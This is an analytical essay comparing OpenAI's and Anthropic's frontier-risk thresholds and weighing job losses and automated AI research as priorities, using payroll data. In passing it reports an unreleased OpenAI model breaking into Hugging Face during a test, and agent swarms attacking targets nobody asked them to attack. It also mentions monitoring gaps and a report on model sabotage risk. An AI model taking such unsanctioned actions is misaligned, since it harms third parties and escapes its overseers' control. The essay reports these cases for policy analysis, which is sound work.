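OpenAI's rules are strictest at the Critical level. If a model reaches that level in biology, cyberattacks or self-improvement, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower High level, the requirements are weaker for self-improvement than for the other two risks. For biology and cyberattacks, OpenAI calls for safeguards against misuse before outside release, but for self-improvement it specifically lists only security controls, which protect things such as the model weights from theft.

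Even the strict rules have exceptions. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic's thresholds are less binding than they used to be. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it couldn't have adequate protections ready before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. Crossing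 a threshold still affects what the company must analyse and publish, but its leaders decide whether the benefits justify going ahead.

Cyberattacks have provided the clearest test of these rules so far. OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It had already announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

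But an incident other than misuse helped prompt the rewrite. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Thresholds generally have this weakness, because a company has to suspect an ability before it takes the precautions meant for it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

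### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion on April 15, 2025. In the same revision, it split up model autonomy and gave self-improvement its own category, citing the risk of a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to track.

The revision introduced five criteria for tracking a harm. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It still bans the use of its products for political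 campaigning or lobbying, and still investigates influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Their report is accurate about the framework but leaves out these other policies.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that persuasion often calls for a response from society but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He points to the old Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He has a good point about severity, because a model that could do that could persuade people to cause almost any of the other harms on the list.

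OpenAI makes a better argument in its governance framework, which says that monitoring after release may be more effective against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That seems reasonable, because a single persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a charity or a propaganda unit asked for it, while a thousand coordinated accounts look suspicious. But this monitoring starts only after a model is released, so it can't delay the release.

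OpenAI has since partly restored manipulation to its list because of legal requirements. It now names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk under its governance framework. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it.

### Testing for automated AI research

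Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. Anthropic uses two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be substantially responsible for the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration.

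Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold improvement in a single year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling each researcher's productivity may not meet the threshold, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

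No single benchmark can show whether either condition has been met. A model might pass every coding test and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run, and an acceleration could come from more chips or staff rather than from the model. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific details of the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, one lower than Anthropic's and one higher. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement comparable to the step from its model o1 to o3, made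 in just four weeks. This speed criterion requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic requires it to be twice as fast.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds at the time, fully automating entry-level AI research. The company added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, as it had also said in the system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It described the assessments as "more subjective than we would like" and therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

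Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, although the company says that adding an earlier or more easily measured one may be sensible. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of competition between developers, but the rewrite removed a threshold just as the tests for it were becoming inconclusive. Finding that a newer model is below the current threshold would be less reassuring than finding it below the old one, because a model has to do much more to cross the current threshold.

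OpenAI's public position in September 2026 was that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This statement concerns the Critical level, and a model could reach High long before fully autonomous RSI began.

OpenAI has also proposed a threshold that isn't tied to a particular harm. *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) suggests that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. To go past the first limit, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models. This shared standard would put human control first, but it would do little about job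 losses, since a fully obedient model could still replace accountants.

### Job losses

These company thresholds do not require a developer to delay a model that it expects to put people out of work. Anthropic could do so voluntarily, since it says it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. The thresholds do slightly more to address the concentration of power. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant for fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics and AI itself, but the company currently tests only AI research.

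Job losses may be missing because they would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. They would build up gradually, and governments could compensate for at least some of them. The losses could still reach the scale that OpenAI calls severe. If two million workers each lost $50,000 a year for two years, the total would be $200 billion.

There are two main reasons for dealing with job losses separately. First, no single model causes the losses. If one company delayed its model, employers could buy a similar one from a competitor and still cut the jobs. Second, the obvious remedies are taxes, training and social insurance, which are matters for governments.

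The first reason is the weaker one because it also applies to misuse. A terrorist can switch to a competitor's model too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both discuss this problem at length, yet they keep their thresholds for biological weapons. The second reason is stronger because a government can't compensate people who have died, while it can replace some of the income a translator loses after a layoff.

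Critics can reply that this arrangement leaves no one responsible for the harm. Developers know what their next model can do, but these rules don't require them to act on its effects on employment. Governments have the remedies but may not respond until the job losses appear in the statistics. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it at least covered the problem in its usage policies and assigned it to its investigators.

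The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, without ranking the three groups. It includes labour market effects among the systemic risks. This helps governments see the problem, but the report can't delay a model's release or fund retraining. Developers could make a modest change by publishing estimates of job displacement. Anthropic already commits to publishing a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months, and could add such an estimate without making it a reason to hold back a model. The estimate would be rough, because the number of jobs lost depends on how employers use the model after its release.

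## The case for putting jobs and economic power first, and what employment data show

The case for putting economic disruption first requires only that companies keep buying whatever does the work most cheaply, not that anyone intends harm or makes a scientific breakthrough. If AI becomes the cheapest option for most jobs, people could lose both their wages and the influence they have because companies and governments need them.

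US payroll records through June 2026 show no economy-wide displacement of workers, but in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of young workers is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in other jobs. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused.

### From cheaper labour to lost influence

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be to people's agency and economic dignity as workers. They think AI safety researchers focus too narrowly on misuse and existential threats. They reason that when software can perform a skill, the supply of that skill rises and its price falls. Workers who sell the skill then lose income, while investors, who live on capital rather than wages, don't. They cite early evidence from Demirci and colleagues, who found that posts for writing and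 coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image-creation jobs fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

Workers could suffer even if they keep their jobs. In the standard economic account, people save during their working years and spend the savings in retirement, which works best if they can roughly predict their income. Hazra and colleagues expect AI to make careers less predictable, so people in threatened occupations would spend less and save more as a precaution.

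*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn by working. If AI did the work, people would receive much less money through wages and have less power over what companies make.

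Competition could bring this about even if most managers disliked it. Suppose one insurer has a person approve every claim, while its rival leaves the decision to an AI system that is faster, cheaper and about as accurate. The first insurer would have to copy its rival or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but few such requirements apply to AI. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to automate.

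Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave states a reason to invest in public education and extend political rights. Relying on people also limits what a government can do, since police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers, and relied on machines for its security, would risk less by ignoring the public. The closest comparison is the rentier state, which is funded largely by sources such as oil and so depends less on its taxpayers.

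Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The milder outcome would be easy to miss, since GDP could grow quickly throughout.

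Taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would then keep serving people's interests. Building AI systems that reliably follow instructions wouldn't solve the problem either, because societies now reward people largely for producing things that others will pay for. If people can no longer do that, somebody would still have to decide what to give them.

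### Objections to the disempowerment argument

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Norway isn't a full test, though, because it still needs its people to work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their profits to lobby for rules that increase those profits. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader objection that they leave out feedback in the other direction, since people who see their position slipping can organise, strike and vote. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects AI's path to branch or reverse, and thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over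 what people expect AI to do.

Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, so a public that has lost economic power would also find it harder to win politically. They explain how resistance could fail, but neither they nor Jedlička estimate how likely that is.

A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have more leverage now than they will later, and the resistance Jedlička describes would have to come early to succeed. This seems to be the best reason to put economic power first, even if the worst effects are decades away.

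Hazra and colleagues claim less in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* than the title suggests. They call their position balanced and ask researchers to work on jobs in addition to catastrophic risks. They don't recommend slowing AI down, because they think development might move elsewhere. They want better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for people whose work is used to train the models.

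Governments already know how to do at least some of this, which is a reason to work on job losses. The concentration of power is much harder to address. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". Anyone ranking risks by tractability should therefore score these two parts of economic disruption separately.

### Why the likelier harm doesn't automatically come first

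Some people would put jobs first because they think mass job loss is more likely than a disaster that kills millions, and such a disaster more likely than human extinction. That order is probably right, and the second comparison is true by definition, since extinction would also kill millions. But the order of likelihood doesn't settle which risk should come first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass unemployment has a 40% chance of happening and would cause two million early deaths, while extinction has a 0.4% chance and would kill eight billion people. The expected deaths are 800,000 from unemployment and 32 million from extinction. Extinction has the higher figure in this example, even though unemployment is 100 times as likely, because it would kill 4,000 times as many people. Unemployment would have to cause 80 million early deaths for the expected deaths to be equal.

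Extrapolating from death rates in past recessions is a shaky way to reach a number that large. A recession shrinks what a country can afford, while automation on this scale would probably expand it, so the government could pay for much more generous support. In their discussion of power, Kulveit and colleagues ask whether it would choose to.

The argument is stronger if it includes Sohl-Dickstein's point that early harms can damage the institutions people will need later. If mass unemployment raised the chance of extinction from 0.4% to 0.6%, that would add 6.4 million expected deaths (40% of 0.2% of eight billion), eight times the direct toll. The case for jobs would then depend mostly on how much unemployment weakens institutions, which is very hard to estimate.

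Hazra and colleagues respond similarly to people who want AI safety to cover only catastrophes, arguing that inequality and declining prosperity could build up until a society becomes unstable. They add, fairly, that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks, though people are also bad at forecasting employment decades ahead.

### What the payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at US firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed group of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, while construction isn't.

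Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several other prominent studies that combine exposure or usage measures with employment records. The method is limited because an occupation can count as highly exposed even if few of its employers use AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and June 2026. In the group of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

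Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

The 19% figure reflects reduced hiring, not a fifth of these young people losing their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline.

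Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to study how people use AI at work. The data distinguish automation, in which the model does a task for someone, from augmentation, in which it helps them do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where automation was common, by about 10% for each standard deviation of automation. Occupations with a lot of augmentation showed no such decline, and workers over 40 in them did slightly better than elsewhere. These results fit the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job. They also make interest rates a less convincing explanation, because rates wouldn't obviously hit beginners hardest in the jobs that people automate with Claude.

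However, the estimates are sensitive to education. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed groups at firms that ADP had followed since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0, not statistically significant |

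Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it's unclear whether that adjustment is right. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, it correctly removes a difference that AI didn't cause. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, it removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. However, the gap also appears in jobs that few graduates do, which suggests that education doesn't explain all of it.

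A bigger concern is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the August update, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

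Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also switched their headline measure to the raw comparison, which doesn't adjust for changes that affected a whole firm. Earlier versions of their paper gave an adjusted decline of 13%, and later 16%. They acknowledge that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

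### Remote work and the weak market for beginners

The main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He thinks remote work is a more likely cause. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to train from a distance.

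The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because language models can often help with jobs that people can do entirely on a laptop. The economists Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this method as closely as they could on payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. They also found this pattern in jobs that people can't do from home. They suspect that the different data explain the disagreement, though Lambert and Schindler also defined junior workers by role instead of age.

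Deming's point about timing is strong evidence against AI as the cause of the initial decline. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* makes the same point with the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. In the earliest reading, from September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's launch, 3.7% of firms said they used AI. Recent graduates had already been doing worse than other workers before the pandemic and again from early 2021. The 3.7% understates how much AI people were using, because employees can paste work into a chatbot without their firm deciding to adopt it. Later surveys of US workers have put adoption near 50%. Still, it's hard to see how a technology that so few firms had adopted could explain much of the decline up to that point.

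The later decline is harder to explain without AI. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs gained ground on workers in unexposed jobs early in the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 points above their earlier relative position. By November 2022 they had lost that gain. The fall Deming describes may have been part of this return to normal, but that doesn't explain why they then dropped about 17 more points over more than three years. Remote work might explain some of the drop if firms took years to realise how badly it suited beginners.

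Another possibility is that the job market is bad for young people in general. *Class of 2026* (2026), a series from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so AI is unlikely to be driving the overall weakness. In another post in the series, EPI blames a low rate of hiring across the economy and notes that the information sector, which has been losing jobs, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

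A general hiring slump would hurt beginners most, because they don't yet have jobs. It could also hurt exposed occupations more, since people typically enter them after university, at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is smaller and noisier. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

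AI probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The effect on graduates as a whole is still modest. According to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was a little over 5% in July, though the difference between their rate and the rate for graduates of all ages seemed to be widening.

### The autumn employment figures

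The latest national figures don't show mass unemployment either. The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0%, compared with 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and employers had slightly more than one opening for every unemployed person.

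Part of the fall in unemployment comes from a shrinking labour force. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Dips By 6,000 Jobs In November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, while the number of people in work rose by only 22,000. Retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of jobs the economy needs to add each month from over 150,000 in 2024 to between zero and 40,000. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work, so it could miss young people who become discouraged because they can't find a first job. The Straits Times' report describes young Americans as almost shut out of the labour market, even with layoffs so low.

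AI is also currently creating jobs, many of them in construction and manufacturing. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Factories added 101,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 after cutting 113,000 in 2025, and construction firms added 95,000 after cutting 4,000. Data centres account for only some of these gains. The construction jobs depend on companies continuing to build, because a finished data centre needs far fewer workers than one under construction.

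### Comparative advantage and new tasks

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would leave people without work. One of their arguments is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Similarly, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them work, if its time were worth more elsewhere.

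Comparative advantage implies that people could still find useful work alongside AI, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on. Their wages depend on how scarce AI is. A surgeon hires a secretary for work she could do herself because she can't copy herself, while a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it can afford. Suppose an hour of computing can replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work. If drug companies will pay $500 for that computing, a shop saves a lot of money by hiring the bookkeeper at $30. But if new data centres bring the price down to $1, the bookkeeper can't charge much more than $1 for the same work.

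Economists who distinguish unemployment from poverty are right that people could live well without wages if they owned enough land or shares, or if the government paid them, as retired people often do. But most people have little wealth beyond their ability to work, and a right to property or a pension is only as secure as the government that enforces it. This reply to the argument about jobs therefore works only if the argument about power can also be answered.

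The other reply is that automation creates new tasks. Hazra and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo, who argued that automation generally brings new tasks in which workers may have an advantage, and Autor, who argued that it also raises demand for the work that remains. The Industrial Revolution put many artisans out of work but created new industries, and computers similarly gave rise to software and online services.

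Kulveit and colleagues answer, following Korinek and Stiglitz, that earlier machines each automated something narrow. A calculator did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. An AI system that can learn most cognitive tasks might learn the new jobs too. The disagreement comes down to speed. Retraining makes sense if a new occupation gives people 20 years of work before AI can do it, but if it gives them only 18 months, few would finish the training before the job disappeared. Past automation supports the economists' view, but no earlier machine could have taken both the old jobs and the new ones.

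### Why low unemployment is weak evidence about faster automation

Partial automation can be good for workers. Suppose an accountant's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI takes over nine of them. She can now do the tenth for ten times as many clients. If clients want ten times as much accounting at the new price, every accountant keeps their job and may earn more. If they want only twice as much, firms need a fifth as many accountants. If AI can also do the tenth task, firms might not need any accountants.

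Employment and pay can therefore look healthy until quite late in automation. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, inspired by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. The model describes one possible future and isn't a forecast, but it shows why rising wages wouldn't rule out a later crash.

Firms need time to buy an AI system, reorganise work around it and change their hiring, so employment figures from mid-2026 partly reflect what AI could do a year or two earlier. They are weaker evidence about the effects of agents that can complete long projects on their own.

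How much the calm should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Take someone who gives a 50% chance to mass displacement in the early 2030s. She might think there was a 90% chance of seeing a normal job market in 2026 if she was right, and a 98% chance if she was wrong. Seeing that normal market should lower her estimate only to about 48%. Someone who had predicted mass displacement by 2026 would have thought a normal market very unlikely, say 10%. Starting from the same 50%, he should now drop to about 9%. (The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real.)

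The same reasoning has to apply to bad news. If low unemployment is weak evidence about the 2030s, so is a 19% gap among young workers, which could close if hiring recovers. Otherwise every outcome would seem to support the same conclusion.

### Data that would separate the two views

Several measures should move differently depending on who is right.

| Measure | If people keep finding new work | If AI reduces the need for people |
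|---|---|---|
| Age of affected workers | The gap stays among beginners or closes | It spreads to experienced workers |
| Leaving and finding jobs | People who leave exposed jobs find others at similar pay | Layoffs rise, and people take worse jobs or stop looking |
| New occupations | They employ many people for years | AI takes them over soon after they appear |
| Labour's share of GDP | It stays near 60% | It falls while GDP grows |

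Age is probably the easiest indicator to watch, because Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure, and the researchers plan to update it monthly. So far, the employment gap is much smaller for workers aged 26 to 30 than for those aged 22 to 25, and it disappears among older groups. A rise in layoffs would also be significant, because most of the evidence so far is about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one possible early sign, a study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

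To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers could check whether firms that use a lot of AI start hiring beginners again after bringing their staff back to the office. Hiring should recover if remote work is the problem, but not if AI is.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can give a misleading picture of its effect on jobs. A company may buy AI because it is already growing, which would make AI appear to create jobs. It may also take customers from a competitor that doesn't use AI and then lays people off, so the job losses would appear at the firm without AI. Repeated surveys of AI use, such as the Census Bureau's, would help show when firms adopted AI but wouldn't fix either problem.

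Employment figures can't show whether people are losing power, since people could lose influence while living comfortably on government payments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. Governments could also publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxing people's work. If that share fell from most of their revenue to a small part of it, then even with unemployment at 4%, the comparison with oil states would be much harder to dismiss.

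## The case for putting automated AI research first

People who put automated AI research first worry about its effect on everything else, including the job losses and concentrated power described above. They make at least four separate arguments, only one of which depends on AI improving itself in a runaway loop.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he called this an intelligence explosion. For half a century this was only a theory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes how models now routinely revise their own outputs and train on data they have generated. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, although no system could yet design its own successor. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer,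 2026) lists several startups in the field, including one called Recursive.

### Other harms would arrive sooner

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that faster AI research could bring forward cyberattacks, biological attacks, labour market disruption and loss of control over AI systems. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

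A harm that comes earlier isn't necessarily larger. A wave of fraud in 2029 may cost about as much as the same wave in 2032, and faster research would also bring medical cures sooner. Arriving early makes a harm worse only if defences speed up less than the threat does.

Chan and colleagues accept that defenses might keep pace with attacks in cybersecurity, since AI can find and fix software flaws as well as exploit them. But in biology, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time. So the argument is strong for biological weapons and much weaker for harms that people can counter with software.

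### Institutions and safety research would have less time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If AI research doubles its pace, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Conitzer quotes a passage from Anthropic's June report about how slowly society would change even if laboratories sped up. For example, more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Anthropic meant the passage to show that daily life would continue at its usual pace, but it also means that voters couldn't react any faster.

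The best objection is that AI could speed up safety research as well. If it helped safety researchers as much as it helped the people making models more powerful, safety research need not fall further behind. Conitzer doubts that people can hand over all of this work. A system built to do the remaining safety research would have to be trustworthy from the start, because nobody could correct the mistake later if it weren't. He also points out that leading models have failed in several ways over the past two years that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. Partial help from AI seems much more plausible, but people would still need time to check the results.

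### Outsiders might not see the most capable systems

Companies use new models internally before they release them, and a model that is good at AI research is especially useful to keep in-house. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the more capable one was unreleased, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

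Companies have reasons to release their models, since they need the revenue and will lose customers to competitors if they wait too long. But Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's call for a slower pace, said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about, as would a rule that delays a model's release without limiting its internal use.

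This argument holds even if AI research doesn't speed up, although secrecy hides more if it does. By itself, the argument is mainly a reason to demand information, because a secret model does no damage if it stays under control and nobody misuses it.

### The leader might pull too far ahead

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A country that automated AI research first might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace. Its rivals might foresee this and attack or threaten it beforehand.

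The table shows how much each of the four arguments depends on speed. The starting points are invented. The last row assumes that some measure of AI capability doubles every year at today's pace, that the leader speeds up once it reaches a certain level, and that its rival reaches that level six months later.

| | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a danger now six years away | 6 years | 3 years | 7 months |
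| AI progress while a two-year law passes | 2 years' worth | 4 years' worth | 20 years' worth |
| Progress hidden by six months of secrecy | 6 months' worth | 1 year's worth | 5 years' worth |
| Leader's capability compared with its rival's | 1.4 times | 2 times | 32 times |

Doubling the pace is enough to cause trouble in the first three rows. In the last row, it turns a 1.4-fold advantage into a twofold one, which a rival could probably tolerate. A lead that nobody can close requires something like what the right-hand column shows, and so probably a runaway loop.

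Even at ten times the pace, the rival in this example stays only six months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the rival, or if the research keeps accelerating. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says US frontier companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than a year. Chan and colleagues say that ideas and capabilities can spread to rivals, and that superhuman AI would still have to wait for experiments and supply chains.

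### What the letter's signers and Amodei want

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

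The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The headline of Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the letter. Some signers aren't sure that pacing is a good idea. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but that he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree or whether the signers would rank this risk above misuse.

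By September, Amodei did want companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The other is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

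He proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
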